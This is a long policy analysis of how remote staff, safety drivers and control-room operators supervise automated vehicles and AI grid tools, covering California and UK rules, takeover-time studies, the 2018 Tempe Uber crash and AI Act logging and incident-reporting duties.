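Great Britain plans to license the company that operates a vehicle with no user-in-charge. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, the licensed operator will have to detect problems during a journey and respond to them. These duties are not yet in force because the government still has to set the detailed conditions in regulations, which it is preparing partly through a call for evidence, *Developing AV Regulatory Framework*.

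The Act also limits how closely a person may supervise. A vehicle does not travel "autonomously" if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention in the driving. A company therefore could not get authorisation for a car that was safe only because a remote worker watched it constantly and stood ready to brake. This limit is sensible because that worker would effectively be the car's driver.

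The Law Commission considered a separate licence for companies that offer remote driving, and how it would relate to the licence for operators of vehicles with no user in charge. It recommended banning remote driving from abroad until international agreements were in place, because British authorities could struggle to hold a driver overseas to account.

### California's rules for remote staff

California's current regulations, adopted on 28 April 2026, cover remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions took effect immediately and others would take effect later. The sections on remote staff do not specify a later start date. These sections apply to test vehicles and, through the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*,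 to commercial services.

| Requirement | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Yes, for each named person | No |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for the previous three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No set standard |
| Training | Certification for each type of driving task | Certification for each type of request |
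| Fatigue | The company must describe how it will assess and reduce it | No specific rule |
| Hours of work | Limits for heavy commercial vehicles only | No specific rule |

Training must cover the automated driving system, the remote tools and when to pass a problem to someone else. A company may assign workers only the types of request they are certified to handle. For example, an assistant certified only to answer questions about blocked lanes could not handle a damaged car. The company runs the training itself and must keep a current list of what each worker is certified to do.

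Both kinds of worker must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow instructions from first responders, such as police and firefighters. During a traffic stop, they must obey police commands and may not move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to.

The rules on working hours have an odd gap. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that the remote driver of a heavy truck may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but the remote driver of a robotaxi has no such limit. Conventional taxi drivers in the state cannot drive for more than 12 hours in a day without a six-hour break. The requirement to describe fatigue measures lets the department question those measures, but it does not limit robotaxi remote drivers' hours.

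California also sets no fixed ratio of vehicles to workers. A company must describe how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants must be available. Its safety case must include a summary of response times and the average and maximum delays in the link to the vehicle. Officials can use this information to examine whether staffing looks adequate.

There is a reasonable argument against a fixed ratio of workers to cars. An ADS needs less help as it improves, so any ratio would soon be out of date. One worker for every ten cars might also be more than needed on a quiet motorway and too few during a flood. But a ratio is easy to check, while it may not be clear whether staffing is "adequate" until it has failed.

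### First responders and emergency zones

On 20 December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. One call stayed on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted the company's chief executive to demand that the robotaxis leave the streets.

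California's legislature had already passed AB 1777 to deal with such calls, but its main duties did not begin until 1 July 2026. From that date, companies applying for the relevant permits must certify that they have a dedicated emergency telephone line, open whenever a vehicle is on a public road. Remote staff who understand the vehicle's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The vehicle also needs a two-way voice device that lets an official standing beside it reach those staff within 30 seconds of asking.

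These certifications cover driverless vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which includes ordinary robotaxis. A separate rule for heavy trucks requires an emergency line that must also be answered within 30 seconds.

The company must also have staff who can act on a call by immobilising the vehicle, letting an official move it, or making it move as the official directs. If the vehicle has a built-in override system, the company must train police and firefighters to use it.

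An emergency official can also close an area to these vehicles by sending the company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies the area by address, junction or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The California DMV sets no deadline for the vehicles to leave, perhaps because an emergency vehicle may be blocking one of them.

Once officials give notice that they want to start sending such messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the information they need.

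The new rules leave in place the California Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi services, according to the law firm Covington. Covington also reports that the California Teamsters, a union, vowed legal action and that state and federal politicians promised to overturn the new rules.

### What companies told US legislators

Remote staff became a political issue in February 2026, when a Waymo executive told a US Senate committee that some of the company's assistants worked in the Philippines. Waymo then told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. It said they worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and that a specialist team in the United States handled crashes and other serious incidents.

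That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, including cars that were parked or charging. Waymo insisted that its assistants advise the ADS and do not drive. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff could drive a car at low speed as a last resort, which would make them remote drivers under California's definition. The companies Markey questioned would not disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether 70 assistants are enough.

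According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the DMV has confirmed that a foreign driving licence counts as valid, so remote staff can work from outside the United States. Remote assistants need no other driving qualification. Remote drivers must also have a good driving record, which the regulations measure with California's own violation points. The DMV may find these points difficult to apply to someone who has driven only abroad.

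Objections to foreign staff concern both jobs and safety. A worker abroad may not know local road markings, and the longer connection can add a short delay, though this matters much less when advising a stationary car than when steering a moving one. Accountability is a stronger concern. If bad advice from a worker abroad contributed to a death, American investigators might be unable to compel that worker to give evidence. Making the company responsible for everything its remote staff do, wherever they work, would partly address this.

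Markey has called for federal rules on remote operations. Neither Congress nor California appears to have enacted a staffing ratio or a ban on staff based abroad. NHTSA lists "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight" as a possible chapter of its updated voluntary guidance, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and is taking comments until at least July 2027.

### When nobody answers

The San Francisco power cut also showed that cars can send requests for help faster than people can respond. Waymo said afterwards that its cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed. The California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

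If 500 cars request help at once, 70 assistants are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, the last car waits more than three minutes. It may then have to request help again at the next junction. On an ordinary evening, the same staff might have no queue. Waymo has since updated its cars to interpret blackout conditions better, so they need to request help less often. This probably helps more than hiring extra staff would.

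California's 30-second rule sets a deadline for answering emergency officials but none for answering requests from the car. Applicants must describe what their vehicles do if the communication link fails or deteriorates, but the rules do not specify what the vehicles should do. German law requires the car to reach a mitigated risk condition if its link to the technical supervisor breaks. A car that requests permission to cross a solid line under German law is already in that condition, so it can wait safely for a reply, but the law gives the supervisor no deadline in seconds.

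Engineers can also deal with a broken link more easily than with an overloaded remote supervision office, because the car can detect that the signal has disappeared. If the link works but the car's request is twentieth in a queue, somebody has to decide how long the car should wait and what it should do next. It might stay put, look for a less obstructive place to stop, or turn round and take another route.

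The UN rules do not yet settle this question. The Secretary-General received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), so it could take effect in early 2027, after the usual objection period. *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (UNECE, 2026), a proposal from the University of Warwick research group WMG, counted 19 references to remote functions in the UN text but found a definition only for remote termination.

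The duty to reach a mitigated risk condition should prevent a car from driving on blindly while it waits for advice. Stopping may be enough on an empty side street, but a waiting car may already have stopped in a traffic lane. If that counts as a mitigated risk condition, the duty has arguably been met. In a separate paper, the UK identified open questions about how to define the condition and what should happen after a vehicle reaches it.

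In its paper on remote support, the UK suggests that countries first agree on the four categories and their definitions, in a supplement that adds no new requirements. They might then write requirements for an ADS that does not receive the support it expects. This order is sensible because negotiators can hardly regulate missing assistance before they agree what assistance is. UNECE's *ADS IWG activities for 2026 and beyond* lists remote assistance among the existing subjects that need amendment or improvement. The drawback of working in this order is the time it takes, since the next drafts may not arrive until January 2029.

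Regulators may also lack evidence about how often automated driving system (ADS) features need remote interaction to get through a driving situation. According to UNECE, the UN working group accepted, with changes, a proposal to give no guidance on reporting such cases.

National authorities do not need to wait for the UN text. In France, the transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility advises that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, its safety demonstration must cover that intervention (DGITM, 2024). An authority applying this advice could ask a company to show what its cars do when a request for remote help goes unanswered for one minute, and for ten minutes.

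Even that would test one car at a time, but the trouble in San Francisco came from many cars needing help at once. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules. The Commission also wants to divide responsibilities between the manufacturer that designs the ADS and the operator that runs the service. That division would matter in a power cut, because the manufacturer determines how often the cars request help and the operator determines how many people are available to respond.

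## Evidence on whether human supervision works

The rules for drivers, remote staff and control-room operators mostly assume that a person told to supervise a machine will notice its errors in time to correct them. Researchers doubted this long before Level 2 cars went on sale. In its accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed studies of people monitoring industrial plants, aircraft and air traffic, and concluded that "humans are very poor at" catching a machine's failures.

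Paying too little attention to a system because it normally works is usually called automation complacency. Research going back to 1982 found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare, so human supervision tends to get worse as a system becomes more reliable.

### How long a takeover takes

In a typical takeover experiment, a volunteer in a driving simulator does some other task while the car drives itself, then has to take control on request. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes one at Delft University of Technology. The simulated car travels at 100 km/h while the participant does a memory exercise. The request comes when the car is seven seconds, or about 190 metres, from a collision. Each participant goes through this nine times, with different traffic and tasks.

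Researchers often measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on the subject. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The first two columns of figures below come from the review, and the last is simple arithmetic.

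| Drivers and situation | Mean | Standard deviation | Two standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic, urgent | 2.58 s | 0.97 s | 4.5 s |
| Younger, no other task, heavy traffic, urgent | 3.52 s | 1.17 s | 5.9 s |
| Younger, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 3.61 s | 1.79 s | 7.2 s |
| Older, reading, light traffic, not urgent | 4.33 s | 1.84 s | 8.0 s |

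The last column matters most for safety. If takeover times followed a bell curve, about 2% of drivers would be slower than these figures. The real distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so the share could well be higher. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an older experiment in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. Some of them were presumably in no hurry, but a Level 3 car on a motorway may start slowing to a stop ten seconds after asking the driver to take over.

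Liang and colleagues report that drivers given very little warning respond quickly but tend to overreact. Lengthening the warning stops helping after a point, and drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

Simulators are good for comparing conditions, such as light and heavy traffic, because researchers can repeat the same near-collision without hurting anyone, but they are less good at predicting what the public will do. In the Delft experiment, the takeover request came 30 to 60 seconds after automated driving began, whereas a commuter may have been reading for half an hour. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which tests warnings that combine smell and sound, used 20 minutes of monotonous driving because long spells with little to do make people sleepy. But its participants had no other task, so it can't show how someone absorbed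 in a film would respond.

Figures from real cars are better, but they probably come from trained test staff who expected trouble, so they are a poor guide to ordinary owners. Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers.

### Noticing a problem without a request

A Level 2 driver has a harder job, because the car may give no warning before it makes a mistake. Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 recordings of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance on real roads. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. For these, they measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance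 switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds.

The drivers may still have been right to take over, because a car that is already closing on another needs a moment to slow down, whoever brakes. Wang and Zhou also found that a takeover was more likely when the assistance let the car close in more sharply than their model of human braking predicted. So drivers seem to notice some of the system's poor decisions.

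However, the dataset only includes moments when a driver took over, so it leaves out system errors that drivers missed and that had no consequences. The cameras filmed the road, so the recordings also don't show where drivers were looking. Many recordings came from volunteers using equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and these volunteers may be keener than most drivers.

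Crash records so far mostly don't show that supervised automation makes driving safer. IIHS (2024), a US road safety institute funded by insurers, reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Its president compared the technology to conveniences such as power windows and heated seats.

It is hard in these studies to separate the effect of Level 2 automation from that of other safety equipment in the same car. Edmunds reports that, in insurers' data, BMW and Mini cars with a package that included emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer property damage claims. The reduction was almost the same, and no larger, for a package that added lane-centring. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without. With adaptive cruise control as well, the reduction was 54%.

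Cars with partial automation had even lower crash rates, but the pattern was similar on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the automation. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the difference. Automotive Fleet points out that neither the insurance claims nor the police reports showed whether the automation was on at the time of the crash. The cars are also several years old now. The data are therefore weak evidence about the newest systems and don't prove that they are safe.

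Some systems that don't depend on a vigilant driver have better results. Emergency braking acts by itself, and IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* links better-rated versions to larger drops in insurance claims. In July 2026, IIHS found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), a statement from an association of state road safety offices. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the driver, because Waymo's cars also have different sensors and can request remote help. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that automated driving needs a person watching the road.

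### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's ADS was driving at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

| Seconds before impact | The ADS | The operator |
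|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her, but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, then suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
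| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The engineers had built in the one-second delay before braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard, and they relied on the operator to handle real emergencies during that second.

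Supervision could have worked here, since the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. But the operator was streaming a video on her phone, and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On an earlier pass along the same road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

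Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. The operator's work was monotonous, as she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the ADS was on, to avoid interference between the two systems. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

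The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

An investigation like this can show in detail why one failure happened, but not how common such failures are. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB did not count how often an operator took over and prevented a crash.

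### Operators without alarms

Operators at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy had almost two hours to respond, compared with seconds for the Tempe operator. Their alarm software failed at about 14:14 on 14 August 2003. According to BTW Media, the company lost its first high-voltage line to contact with a tree at 15:05:41, and the failures became an uncontrollable regional blackout about an hour later.

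NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect that the alarms had stopped. They did not know that three high-voltage lines had gone out of service, and they "took no action" that might have contained the outage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, which cited the official inquiry.

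NERC held FirstEnergy's operators partly responsible for not recognising that their alarm system had failed. Ninety minutes without a new alarm should perhaps have seemed odd, but a missing alarm is much harder to notice than a ringing one, and a quiet screen normally means that the grid is fine. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* placed responsibility on the company, which had no procedures to keep its operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working and did not routinely analyse what would happen if it lost another line.

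The operators had enough time, but they relied on software to alert them when something needed their attention, as users of an AI outage warning would.

### Tests of operators with AI advice

The best-documented European test is of GridOptions, a Dutch tool that proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it in TenneT's control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding the congested hours and choosing a strategy. Nobody failed a task, although four needed some help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Trust in AI scored a moderate 69.

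Three operators rated the tool's usability at 92 and their workload at zero, but the researchers had picked two of them because they had done so well in the first round. The zero workload also suggests that the test was easy. The operators were planning ahead using a forecast of up to 24 hours, with no storm or phone calls to handle.

The bigger limitation, which Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge, is that the tool never gave poor advice during the test. Their results show that operators can use GridOptions, but not whether they would catch its mistakes, which is what lawmakers need to know to write rules on human oversight.

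No published grid experiment appears to have measured how often trained operators reject bad AI advice, but experiments in other fields suggest how to do it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) divided participants in a simulated chemical plant into two groups, one with AI suggestions and one without. That design can show whether advice helps, and adding a third group that sometimes received wrong advice would show how often people follow it. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET has written test protocols for grids, railways and air traffic that include simulated cyberattacks and failures and measure operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database.

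### Why seconds are not enough

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes an assistant that recommends switching actions in under three seconds and leaves the decision to the operator. In the earlier example of a line expected to fail in six minutes, the operator would still have nearly all of the six minutes to decide.

Suppose that a large power station fails and the grid's frequency reaches its lowest point ten seconds later. The assistant takes three of those seconds, and an operator who responds as fast as the average driver in the takeover studies takes another 2.7 before the first input. That leaves about four seconds to read the recommendation, check it against the state of the grid and wait for the switching to take effect. This estimate is optimistic, since a driver only has to turn a wheel. An operator as slow as the slowest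 readers in the takeover table would not act until after the low point. Protection relays act far too fast for anyone to intervene.

In the Tempe crash, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the ADS identified the emergency, and it needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. Even if the system had sounded its alert at that moment, the operator would have had roughly a tenth of a second to react.

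### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who supervise automated systems can end up absorbing blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Blaming the person nearest the failure, who had little control over what happened, protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

Elish's main examples come from nuclear power and aviation. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct display of the coolant level, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. Elish also points out that certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, whether or not a pilot can realistically take over in that time. The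 ten-second minimum in UN Regulation 157 partly follows the same logic.

The Tempe crash fits the theory only in part. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. But she had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, because she could have watched the road. Marc Green disputes this in *Death By Uber 4*, arguing that a loss of vigilance is inevitable after so many uneventful trips. He criticises the NTSB for accepting this but still naming the operator as the probable cause. His argument goes too far, because the operator was streaming a video, which is a choice in a way that a wandering mind is not. But he is right that Uber could have predicted the problem and was much better placed to prevent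 it.

Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He argues that these policies also do harm because they make flawed systems look safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and to submit the plan to public review, before adopting an algorithm.

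Green was writing about government decisions, and a certified grid operator may be a better supervisor than an official reviewing case files. His demand for evidence still applies to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which does not expressly require testing how real operators respond to wrong advice from the AI. His argument gives less support for removing the supervisor. An attentive person would probably have saved the woman in Tempe, and removing the operator would not prevent a company from blaming the pedestrian instead.

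### Making supervision work better

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, expanded training, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed a camera system that alerts operators and their supervisors when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB thought these changes began to address the problem. Training alone would have been a weak remedy, because the operator in the crash had already completed a three-week course, and Uber's training covered jaywalking pedestrians.

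Driver monitoring helps most with long or repeated distraction. In Tempe, a warning at UN Regulation 171's five-second limit would have come about one second before impact, when the operator looked up anyway. But a system that responded to the earlier 26.5-second glance, or to the 23 glances in the final three minutes, might have ended the trip before the car reached the pedestrian.

For control rooms, researchers expect more from better interfaces. Marot, Rozier and colleagues, who worked at the French grid company RTE, argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators could not keep absorbing more information from more applications, and proposed bringing it together in one interactive system. The GridOptions tool presents several strategies with evidence for and against each. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*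 (2025), Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues expect this approach to reduce blind acceptance and blind rejection of the AI's recommendations, because the operator has to compare options. They also describe an assistant that alerts the operator in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. Such alerts would help with many errors, but not with those the assistant makes with high confidence.

Reducing the number of alerts is also risky. If a tool raises 50 warnings a week and only one is real, operators will learn to ignore the tool. A supplier can raise the threshold until only five warnings remain, but the real one may be among the 45 removed. Uber's one-second delay was also an attempt to deal with false alarms, and it suppressed the response to a real emergency.

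The most promising change is to give people decisions they have time to make. Engineers already supervise governors this way. Uber had also set limits for its test cars, including a top speed and a ban on driving in heavy rain or snow, but it allowed them to drive at night with software that did not account for jaywalkers. Its operators had already reported encountering jaywalkers. Someone reviewing those limits would have had weeks to spot the danger.

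## Records, disclosure and incident reports

Anyone reviewing a system's limits, as someone should have reviewed Uber's, needs to know how the system has behaved. Laws on grid and vehicle AI therefore require several kinds of disclosure for different readers, though people often call them all "transparency".

| Kind of disclosure | Who receives it | Grid example | Vehicle example |
|---|---|---|---|
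| Information for users | The people who operate or rely on the system | Instructions that state how accurate a load-shedding tool is | A manual that explains when the driver must take over |
| Records | Investigators, usually after a failure | A log of the tool's recommendations | Sensor data from the seconds before a crash |
| Reports | A regulator, by a deadline | Notice of a blackout | Notice of a crash |
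| Publication | Anyone | A public register of AI systems | Crash data on a government website |

A company can keep good records and still disclose them poorly. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise had video of the dragging. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, the company lost its permit after claims that it had paused the video before that point.

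### Instructions and logs for grid AI

From December 2027, a provider that sells a new high-risk AI system for electricity supply in the EU must include instructions for use. The contents required by Article 13 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, include the accuracy the deployer can expect, any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it, the human oversight measures, and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. If a provider knows that its load-shedding tool performs worse when substation readings arrive late, it must warn the power company in the instructions. The Act does not require anyone to pass this warning on to the customers the tool might disconnect.

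Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let both the provider and the deployer monitor how it performs. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists what the log must contain, including when each use began and ended and who checked the result, but it has no such list for electricity. A supplier could therefore argue that a log of the tool's recommendations is enough, even if it omits whether the operator accepted them. After a blackout, an investigator would want to know what the tool recommended, whether the operator accepted it, what readings the tool had received and which software version was running.

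Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months is short for a grid. The official inquiry into the 2003 North American blackout published its final report almost eight months after the event. Investigators would presumably secure the logs soon after a large blackout, but a series of poor recommendations might come to light only a year later, when the logs may already have been deleted. By comparison, NERC generally requires companies to keep, for three years, evidence of who was on duty in the control room.

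### When a European supplier must report

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as death or serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes that the AI system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately.

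The two-day deadline might rarely apply, because the disruption must be "irreversible". If a faulty tool blacks out a city for six hours, engineers have reversed the disruption once they restore power. On a literal reading, the deadline might apply only if the failure also wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. A regulator could argue that the blackout was still irreversible because customers cannot get those six hours back. The blackout might also count as a serious incident if it killed someone or seriously harmed property, but the company would then have 10 or 15 days to report it.

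Article 73 also reduces the duty for providers that already report under equivalent EU rules. These could include a grid company that builds its own tool. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive normally requires a critical entity to notify its authority of a significant disruption within 24 hours. This notice is due sooner than an Article 73 report and must cover the cause as far as the company knows it, but the directive doesn't specifically require information about AI.

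The public will probably learn little from the registration of these systems. Article 49 requires providers to enter most high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database that is largely open to the public. Providers of critical infrastructure systems instead register them at national level, and the Act does not require the national registers to be public.

Keeping the list private makes sense for security, because an attacker could use a public list to learn which software protects which network. But it also prevents customers and researchers from finding out whether a power company uses high-risk AI at all. A national authority could publish the kinds of tool in use, and how many companies use them, without revealing where.

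### American reports on grid disturbances

US grid companies already report serious disturbances to the Department of Energy on Form DOE-417. They have one hour to report the most urgent events, such as disconnecting 100 MW or more of customer demand in an emergency, and six hours if more than 50,000 customers lose power for at least an hour. A NERC standard, EOP-004-4, separately requires reports of many of the same events within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day, and NERC accepts DOE-417 for these reports.

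If the operator in the earlier storm example follows the AI tool's advice to disconnect 150 MW, the company must alert the department within an hour, whether the advice was right or wrong. The form's list of causes includes severe weather, equipment failure, cyber events and operator action, but not AI. A company that had followed bad advice could mention the tool in the written description, but would most likely tick "operator action". The official record would then attribute the outage to the operator, much as Elish's theory predicts, and nobody could use the forms to count the outages that AI contributed to.

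The form is for emergencies, so it makes sense to keep it short. An hour after a blackout, few companies would know whether a model's output had misled anyone. But companies must also send a final report, normally within 72 hours, and a question there about automated advice would add very little work.

Neither the American forms nor Article 73 would normally capture a wrong recommendation that an operator rejected, because nothing went wrong on the grid. These cases would be some of the best evidence of whether human oversight works.

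### What vehicle recorders store

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data from before and during a crash. Under UN rules, it covers about five seconds before the crash, including speed, braking, accelerator use, seat belts and airbags. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule to extend the US pre-crash recording period from five seconds to 20. The recorders were designed for human drivers, and they can show that a car braked without showing whether a person or the software applied the brakes.

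Under UN Regulation 157, a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records when the automated driving system (ADS) switches on or off, issues a takeover request, begins an emergency manoeuvre or detects a severe failure. Each entry includes the time and a software identifier. The DSSAD must have room for at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation equates with six months of use. Investigators can use these records to tell whether the human or the ADS was driving, but not how the ADS classified an object in the road.

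The new UN rules, Regulation 185 and its parallel text, also cover a DSSAD, but countries are still working out parts of the scheme. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK raised questions about what a vehicle should record after it reaches a mitigated risk condition or leaves its operational design domain.

Rules for event data recorders in automated vehicles are at an earlier stage. A new UN group held its first meeting on 30 November 2026. The Netherlands has proposed that the group draft requirements for these vehicles and consider how to make data survive a fire and recorders trigger more easily. A recorder that triggers only on a sharp change in speed can miss a collision with a pedestrian, because the impact may barely slow the car.

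China's mandatory standard, GB 44497-2024, has applied to new types of automated vehicle since January 2026. It requires time-stamped entries like those in a DSSAD, as well as data on the vehicle's motion, its surroundings and the person in the driver's seat around the time of a collision. These records give investigators more information than the list in Regulation 157 does.

The California DMV requires companies to certify that their vehicles store a read-only record of sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before any collision in autonomous mode. The data must be preserved for three years. In the Tempe crash, a record of that length would have covered the whole period in which Uber's software kept reclassifying the woman.

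### In-service reports under the UN rules

Authorities approve a design before anyone has much experience of it on the road, so the new UN rules require the manufacturer to keep monitoring its ADS in service and to report safety problems to the authority. Earlier UN guidelines recommended quick reports on safety-critical occurrences and periodic reports on everything else. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles takes this approach, giving manufacturers a month to report urgent matters and requiring a yearly report on the rest. Regulation 185 is not yet in force, and the European Commission has already proposed amending its reporting provisions.

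The Commission also wants to make more use of warning signs before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 it presented research on safety performance indicators to the UN working group. Some indicators count past harm, while others track precursors such as near misses. The researchers tested several indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832.

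Those results are promising, but the American study covered human drivers. An ADS that reacts faster than a person might be able to follow another car more closely without the same danger, so regulators could not simply adopt the same thresholds.

### The federal crash-reporting order

NHTSA has no type-approval system, so it relies on a Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, that requires named companies to report certain crashes. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

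The order covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash because its system switched off just before it. In October 2021, for example, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds after its automated driving system shut down.

| What happened | ADS | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
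| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | 5 days | No report on this ground |
| Property damage is likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report on this ground |
| There was less damage, but the automated vehicle hit another vehicle or object, or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the following month | No report on this ground |

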